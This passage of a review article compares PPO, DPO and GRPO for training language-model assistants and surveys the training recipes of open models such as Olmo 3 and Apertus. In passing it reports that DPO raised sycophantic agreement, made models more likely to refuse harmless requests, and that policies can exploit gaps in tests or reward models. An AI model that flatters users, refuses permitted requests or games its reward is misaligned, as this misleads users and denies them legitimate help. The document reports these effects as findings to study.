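| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
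| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Helpful and Harmless | +1.0 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Mean | +1.3 | +2.9 | +2.3 | −2.5 | 57.7 | 58.4 |

PPO had a higher average than DPO on every dataset, and its mean lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant. But the results in individual areas varied widely between datasets. PPO's lead in safety comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO lowered the safety score from the SFT model's 91.8 to 67.3 and PPO lowered it to 79.4. On the other four datasets, DPO was slightly ahead in safety on average. Most of PPO's lead in reasoning comes from the Nectar dataset.

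Coding is the only one of these areas in which PPO beat DPO on all five datasets. The SFT model scored 45.1 on coding, while DPO averaged 43.5 and PPO 46.4, so more than half of PPO's lead comes from DPO making the model worse. None of the five datasets is mainly about writing programs to a specification, so PPO's advantage may come more from preserving coding ability than from teaching it.

Ivison and colleagues explain PPO's lead in reasoning differently. Models trained with PPO were far more likely to reason step by step, even without examples that showed them how. PPO models also scored 3.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 on average, though the two methods were almost equal in instruction following overall. PPO can therefore lead on a test based on a judge's preferences even when the methods are almost equal on a broader average. This may be why PPO led by only 0.1 points on the Helpful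 and Harmless data here, but won more comparisons in the dialogue test.

### Data matters more than the algorithm

Changing the dataset affected scores much more than changing the method. Across the five datasets, average scores differed by up to 6.3 points with both DPO and PPO, about nine times the mean gap between the two methods. In a wider test of DPO on 14 datasets, Ivison and colleagues found that average scores ranged from 51.5 with Chatbot Arena data from 2024 to 61.0 with UltraFeedback, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model.

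The gains were concentrated in a few areas. Training on UltraFeedback raised truthfulness from 56.6 to 69.3 and instruction following from 44.2 to 52.8, but no dataset changed factual knowledge by more than about a point. Preference training seems to affect how a model answers much more than its factual knowledge.

More pairs didn't guarantee a better model. HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs gave an average score of 58.0, almost the same as the 58.1 from about 159,000 Helpful and Harmless pairs. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both have separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, which can be averaged to decide which response is better. For UltraFeedback, using this average instead of a single overall rating raised the model's score from 60.3 to 61.0, a gain as large as PPO's mean advantage over DPO.

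Ivison and colleagues conclude that correctly judging which response is better matters more than the quality of the responses. By contrast, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and less on the rejected ones. The common practice of making the two responses in a pair more different helps largely because it improves the chosen one. The two findings may be compatible, since more careful ratings also lead to better chosen responses.

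With PPO, a developer can also change the reward model and the prompts. The table shows PPO results on UltraFeedback prompts with four reward models, two trained on UltraFeedback alone and two on a mixture of datasets. The best-of-16 column gives the improvement over the SFT model when the reward model selects the best of 16 samples, without PPO training.

| Reward model | Best-of-16 gain | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
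|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | +5.8 | 53.0% | 26.1% | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | +7.3 | 51.0% | 25.7% | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | +10.3 | 58.0% | 26.7% | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | +9.5 | 51.5% | 31.6% | 61.8 |

A better reward model doesn't automatically produce a better policy. With UltraFeedback, the 70-billion-parameter reward model was much better at picking responses, but it raised the final average by only 0.6 points. Most of that gain came from a 5-point rise in accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the mixture scored highest on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models rank responses, but it led to the lowest average after PPO.

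A large reward model was more useful when the prompts matched the task. PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy on GSM8K from 46% to 62% when it used the benchmark's training questions without their solutions. DPO cannot use questions alone in this way because it needs labelled responses. However, adding mathematics and coding prompts to PPO's general mix lowered its overall average from 62.8 to 62.4.

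Ivison and colleagues repeated the main comparison on a newer model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and PPO again beat DPO with the standard prompts. They write that DPO did better than PPO in these runs, but their results table shows the reverse for those prompts. The SFT model averaged 61.3 and DPO 64.1, while PPO reached 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. PPO did worse than DPO only with added mathematics and coding prompts, averaging 58.9 because its reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The later Tulu 3 project found untuned PPO slightly behind DPO.

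### Code

The gap between PPO and DPO was widest in programming. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama on APPS and on CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems. Both use automatic tests to determine whether a program is correct.

For iterative DPO, the starting model wrote five programs per problem, which were labeled correct or incorrect by running the tests. If none was correct, a solution from the dataset became the chosen response. The APPS scores in the table are the share of problems solved within five attempts. On CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, checked them against the example tests in the problem description and submitted ten for the hidden tests.

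| Test and model size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory, 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS, introductory, 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| APPS, introductory, 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition, 7B | 2.8% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| APPS, competition, 13B | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| APPS, competition, 34B | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, 34B | 15.2% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

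Iterative DPO never improved on the SFT model. PPO didn't either at 7 billion parameters, but its advantage grew with model size. A larger model probably solves more problems by chance at first, which gives PPO more successes to reinforce. The PPO results are for a tuned version, and the basic version had done much worse than SFT on APPS.

After one pass through the training data, a model trained with ordinary DPO solved 0% of the problems in CodeContests and wrote meaningless fragments. Xu and colleagues had trained it on correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause, since a correct program and an incorrect one can differ by a single symbol, but Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

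They found that DPO depended heavily on its reference model. On APPS with 13 billion parameters, DPO solved 12.8% of all problems when the reference was the fine-tuned Code Llama, but only 0.24% when it was the model without fine-tuning. PPO solved 15.1% with fine-tuning and 13.8% without. DPO therefore needs SFT on similar programs to work at all, while PPO works nearly as well without it.

PPO benefits when the reward comes from tests instead of human preferences. Tests can label any number of new programs correctly with almost no effort, so PPO doesn't need a learned reward model and cannot exploit the errors of one. The policy can still exploit gaps in the tests, but these are much smaller than the errors of a model trained to predict human preferences. Tests also score each program on its own, so two programs that don't run both get a reward of zero, whereas a person comparing them may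 prefer the clearer one.

These results show that PPO can optimise a reliable reward on a hard task. The experiment involved no human preferences, so it doesn't show that PPO would lead by as much when the reward is learned from noisy human choices. Bad labels can't explain DPO's failure on code, because the tests supplied nearly perfect labels.

The DPO loss can also work when a program checks the answers. In the mathematics experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO performed about as well as GRPO. On problems from the NuminaMath collection, offline DPO solved 36.4%, online DPO 39.6% and GRPO 38.8%. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, they solved 28.8%, 32.9% and 33.6%, respectively.

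They built their pairs only from the model's own answers. When the answers to a problem were all right or all wrong, they skipped it instead of using an outside solution. The chosen answers lost little likelihood during training, and adding an imitation term did not help. Mathematics and programming differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the way Xu and colleagues built their pairs contributed to DPO's poor results on code.

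### Whether the order has held in 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons on assistant tasks mostly use GRPO instead of PPO, so they test reinforcement learning in general more than PPO itself. Lanchantin and colleagues evaluated their chat experiments on AlpacaEval 2 with a second judge, the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and got these results.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% |
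| Offline DPO | 53.2% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 75.2% |

Reinforcement learning still beat offline DPO by a wide margin, but so did online DPO. On Arena-Hard, GRPO led online DPO instead when GPT-4o was the judge, but that order may depend on the judge. Two columns in the paper's main results appear to be swapped. For AlpacaEval with GPT-4o, the main table lists 21.3% for the starting model and 60.1% for online DPO, while another table lists 32.0% and 62.8%. If the columns are swapped, 60.1% is online DPO's Arena-Hard score with GPT-4 as the judge, ahead of GRPO's 55.0%.

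The training tasks again mattered more than the choice between the two online methods. Online DPO on chat requests alone lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, while online DPO on mathematics raised it to 58.7%. Training on both gave 57.3% on MATH-500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o, and the AlpacaEval score was slightly higher than after training on chat alone. A developer who compares methods only by chat win rate could miss a serious loss of ability on other tasks.

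Two specialised projects add limited evidence. *TherapyGym* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to hold therapy conversations. It compared DPO and GRPO using the same starting model, patient profiles and automatic judge, and about the same number of judged dialogues. Offline DPO improved on the starting model, so the judge's preferences were useful even without sampling during training. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which adapted a Llama model to statistics, began with GRPO but switched to DPO after finding that changes to the settings or data mix tended to raise performance on some tests while lowering it on others. This is evidence that GRPO took effort to tune, but it does not show which method gives better quality because the comparison was not controlled.

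In Li's tests on school mathematics, the result also depended heavily on the version of reinforcement learning. Of the three GRPO variants tested at 1.5 billion parameters, only the best beat DPO. The other two scored 39.6% and 5.2% on GSM8K after one pass through the data. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO beat even the best variant, 34.0% to 32.5%. The study did not run reinforcement learning on the larger models, so it does not show whether the lead at 1.5 billion persists at the sizes that most assistants use.

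## What developers of open models use now

Teams that train full-size assistants seldom publish controlled comparisons of PPO and DPO, but several describe their recipes and some of the tests behind them. DPO replaces reinforcement learning in the earlier reports, while later recipes include both as training stages.

### From replacement to partner

Two models made DPO popular in 2023. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used it to train *Zephyr*, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they used the response GPT-4 had scored highest as the chosen response and picked the rejected response at random from the others. A month later, the TÜLU 2 team at the Allen Institute for AI used DPO to train a 70-billion-parameter model. Neither team needed new human labels or a reward model.

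Meta scaled DPO up to a model with 405 billion parameters. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues (2024) describe alternating SFT and DPO over several rounds, collecting new preference data as the models improved. They also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions, though they published no figures for this comparison. They added an imitation term to the DPO loss to keep the chosen responses from becoming less likely during training.

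Tülu 3 added reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes both Tülu 3 and its successor Olmo 3 as trained in three stages: SFT, DPO and this kind of reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) calls that sequence typical of current practice.

Three recent reports show how the order can vary. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the Allen Institute's open models, some of which answer directly ("Instruct") while others reason at length first ("Think"). *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes small models from the French company Mistral. The third report, by Xu, Turki and colleagues, covers Apertus 1.5.

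| Model | Stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| Zephyr, TÜLU 2 | SFT, DPO |
| Llama 3 | SFT and DPO, repeated |
| Tülu 3, Olmo 3 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | SFT, online DPO |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | SFT, GRPO, online DPO |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion parameters | SFT, reinforcement learning, online DPO, charter alignment |
| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion parameters | SFT, reinforcement learning, offline DPO, online DPO |

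Charter alignment is a short final stage in which the model learns from a judge's written feedback on how well its responses follow Apertus's published principles.

### How Olmo 3 and Apertus make their pairs

Most of Olmo 3's preference pairs involve no human judgement. For the Think models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model generated the chosen response to each prompt, and a 0.6-billion-parameter one generated the rejected response. This method, called delta learning, assumes that the larger model's response is usually better and that the policy learns more from the difference between the two responses than from either alone.

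Ettinger and colleagues compared further SFT with DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT and averaged 70.3 over ten tests. Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses paired with weaker ones raised it to 72.9. They suspect that the model had already learned from better examples and had nothing more to gain from imitating these, but that the contrast with weaker responses still provided a direction for improvement.

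The Instruct models' data was more varied, with about 125,000 pairs made by delta learning, 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 from longer conversations. The first set of judged pairs used a stronger judge and newer models to write the responses, but it did no better than the previous generation's data. Most of the responses were good, so the two in a pair differed too little. Adding weak models to the pool raised the average over nine tests from 55.4 to 56.3, and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised it to 57.4.

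Delta learning alone scored 57.6 on average, and adding the judged pairs raised the score to 60.4. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the two sources complement each other, but about 70% of the gain comes from a single reasoning test, BigBench Hard. The benefit of combining them may therefore be narrower than it appears from the average.

The Apertus team also sought a wide contrast between chosen and rejected responses. It reused Olmo 3's prompts, collected responses to each from 24 models, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the chosen responses averaged 4.90 and the rejected ones 1.13. The judge was one of the 24 models and wrote 21.6% of the chosen responses, so Xu, Turki and colleagues can't rule out that it favoured its own style.

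Training on pairs made this way can give a model unwanted habits. Larger models tend to write longer responses, so the Olmo team dropped chat pairs whose responses differed by more than 100 tokens. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the final model was better after reinforcement learning. The team suggests that shorter answers made better use of the limited response length in that stage.

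A less visible habit is sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with a user's claim instead of assessing it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the rate of such agreement more than doubled after DPO in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training only on the judged pairs raised the rate less than training only on the delta-learning pairs. Developers who save labelling effort by assuming the larger model's response is better may need to test for such side effects.

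### Fixed pairs, fresh samples or both

Mistral chose online DPO for all its Ministral 3 assistants. For each pair of fresh samples, a reward model estimates the probability q that the first response is better, and the loss gives weight to both outcomes:

loss = −q × log sigmoid(gap) − (1 − q) × log sigmoid(−gap),

where the gap is the first response's implicit reward minus the second's. Like DP3O's soft labels, this stops training from widening the gap indefinitely. The team also calibrated the reward model's probabilities and rescaled the loss to make it less sensitive to beta.

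Fresh samples let the team correct faults in the model's own responses that a fixed dataset written by other models may not contain. For example, if a response falls into an endless loop, the program automatically marks it as the worse one. Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues report that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than SFT and offline DPO, but they give no figures for the comparison.

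The Apertus 1.5 team compared offline DPO, online DPO and two combinations, one that ran offline training before online training and one that mixed fixed and fresh pairs at every step. The offline runs used length-normalised DPO, which had beaten the standard loss in the team's earlier sweeps. In the table, the smaller model starts from an SFT checkpoint and the larger model from one already trained with reinforcement learning. "Broken output" means degenerate text.

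| Training | 8B, development tests | 8B, held-out tests | 70B, average | 70B, tokens per response | 70B, broken output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.4 | 49.3 | 54.0 | 253 | 10.6% |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 | 56.1 | 501 | 10.6% |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 | 55.5 | 231 | 2.2% |
| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 | – | – | – |
| Mixed at every step | 55.5 | 53.8 | 55.6 | 242 | 1.1% |

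On the smaller model, both combinations beat online DPO alone by 1.5 to 1.8 points on tests not used in development. The team still released a model trained with online DPO alone. When the team repeated the comparison on four later checkpoints, online DPO did as well as the mixture, so the mixture was no longer worth the extra data and training.

The larger model needed both offline and online DPO. Reinforcement learning had cut its average response from 367 to 253 tokens, and online DPO kept the responses short. Offline DPO made them longer but didn't reduce the broken output. For the released model, offline DPO followed by online DPO raised the average response to 495 tokens and cut broken output to 3.3%.

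The comparison on the larger model may understate how well online DPO works, because those runs used the learning rate and beta that had failed on an earlier 70-billion-parameter Apertus model. The released model used half that learning rate in its online stage.

In the sweep that selected the online learning rate for the smaller model, a software fault caused the program to sample every response from the starting model instead of the current policy. Even so, the best run raised the average from 51.7 to 56.1, compared with 55.4 for offline DPO. The model's own responses were therefore useful even when out of date, though the two methods also used different judges.

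### What each stage adds

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks mainly targets mathematics, code and instructions with a verifiable constraint, such as a word limit. Preference training is meant to improve the other qualities of a good answer. The scores of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models show both effects. AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming and IFBench tests precise instructions.

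| Test | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Think: longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

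In Olmo 3, DPO raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, by 27.5 points for the Instruct model and 9.5 for the Think model. Reinforcement learning then lowered it. The Think model's longest reinforcement learning run removed all of DPO's gain while nearly doubling the IFBench score. The training prompts for reinforcement learning included general chat, with responses scored by a language model, so the decline wasn't simply due to leaving out chat prompts.

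But DPO also improved mathematics and programming, as Olmo's developers intended when they built preference pairs from the outputs of a strong and a weak reasoning model. The Apertus results show the same overlap, with the two stages in the opposite order.

| Test | 8B: SFT | 8B: RL | 8B: DPO | 70B: SFT | 70B: RL | 70B: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, mathematics | 43.2 | 47.0 | 54.2 | 44.2 | 56.2 | 63.2 |
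| HumanEval, programming | 85.3 | 86.0 | 83.2 | 89.6 | 91.8 | 88.6 |
| IFEval, precise instructions | 80.2 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 83.5 | 90.8 | 89.8 |
| BFCL v3, use of tools | 32.2 | 39.8 | 52.9 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 56.0 |
| AlpacaEval, chat | 20.0 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 22.6 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
| Average, development tests | 47.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 | 52.2 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
| Average, held-out tests | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.6 | 53.2 | 55.7 | 56.4 |

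For the smaller model, DPO raised the mathematics score more than reinforcement learning did. This may be partly because the reinforcement learning run was short, and its scores were still rising when it ended. At 70 billion parameters, DPO raised the development average by 5.9 points but the held-out average by only 0.7. The held-out tests don't cover chat or tool use, where DPO helped most, but the gap is still a reason not to treat the 5.9 points as a general improvement. Both models also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

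In a separate test, the Apertus team skipped reinforcement learning and applied DPO directly to the 8-billion-parameter SFT model. Online DPO raised IFEval from 80.2 to 86.1, even though its judge scored only how helpful each response was. Reinforcement learning, with programs checking each constraint, reached 85.8. Offline DPO left the score almost unchanged at 80.0. Online DPO after reinforcement learning reached 89.6, so each method added something the other had missed. Whether a program can check a task is therefore only a rough guide to which method will improve performance on it.

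### Before or after reinforcement learning

Olmo's developers run DPO before reinforcement learning because it provides a better starting point. They compared reinforcement learning with and without DPO first on ten tests, using the 7-billion-parameter Think model.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

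Each figure comes from a single run. The model with all three stages scored higher on eight of the ten tests than the one without DPO, and its lower scores on the other two were within the usual variation between runs. Before reinforcement learning began, it was also more likely to answer AIME problems correctly at least once in 32 attempts, which gives reinforcement learning more correct answers to reinforce.

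Mistral uses online DPO as the last training stage because its reasoning models were good at hard problems but weaker in conversation. The reward model scores only the visible answer, with the reasoning removed. Online DPO substantially raised the chat scores of the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. The 3-billion-parameter model hardly improved on public tests, but Mistral released the version trained with online DPO because it did better in internal human evaluations.

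Olmo's chat scores fell during long reinforcement learning, which is a reason to put preference training last, but the comparison of starting points supports putting it first. These experiments can't show which order is better, because Olmo's comparison has no run with DPO last and Apertus's has none with DPO first.

### Recipes without a preference loss, and undisclosed ones

Ettinger and colleagues note that most recent open projects on reasoning models omitted preference training. OpenThoughts3 and s1 used only SFT. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, and the Olmo team released similar models for research. SmolLM3, by contrast, used SFT and preference training but no reinforcement learning.

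Alibaba's Qwen team appears to have moved away from DPO. Its Qwen 2.5 recipe used offline DPO followed by GRPO, but the main Qwen 3 recipe has no DPO stage and uses two stages of reinforcement learning, one for reasoning and one for general use. Rufus-Air, from 2026, also uses reinforcement learning without a DPO stage.

Developers can also use reinforcement learning for training they once did with preference losses. In the second of Ministral 3's two GRPO stages, a language model checks each response against a list of criteria written for that prompt, and the reward is the fraction of the criteria that the response meets. Mistral still added online DPO afterwards, which suggests that such criteria miss some of what people prefer.

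Closed laboratories have disclosed much less. OpenAI described the InstructGPT pipeline in detail in 2022, but its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms the use of RLHF while withholding the training method. When OpenAI announced its o1 reasoning model in 2024, it credited large-scale reinforcement learning without naming the algorithm. These disclosures don't rule out a direct loss at some stage. Mistral has mentioned a preference-tuned version of Mistral Medium 3, one of its closed models. Ministral models learned more from imitating that version than from imitating one that had only been through SFT, and the advantage lasted after their own preference training. A model can therefore gain some of the benefits of preference training by imitating a preference-tuned teacher.

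### Why adoption is weak evidence of quality

Cost and engineering influence these choices as much as quality does. Reinforcement learning on long answers requires a system that generates text fast enough to keep up with training. In Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter run, 20 servers generated responses for 8 that trained the model, and the training servers still spent 75% of their time waiting. The first run of the 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 days, and a repeat with better software took 6. A team without such software has a good reason to choose offline DPO, even if it expects a slightly worse model.

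Publishing data and code also helps a training recipe spread. Zhang, Liu and Wei ran all three training stages only to study whether outsiders can detect which texts a model was trained on. They could build on Olmo 3's open model, and used 32 A100 GPUs and about 260,000 preference pairs.

The recipes are also related. TÜLU 2, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 come from the same institute, and Apertus's developers reused Olmo's prompts. Ivison, who led the comparison of PPO and DPO on TÜLU 2, also co-wrote the Olmo 3 report. Olmo 3 still uses DPO for its preference stage, so even developers who have measured a small advantage for PPO may decide that it isn't worth the extra work.
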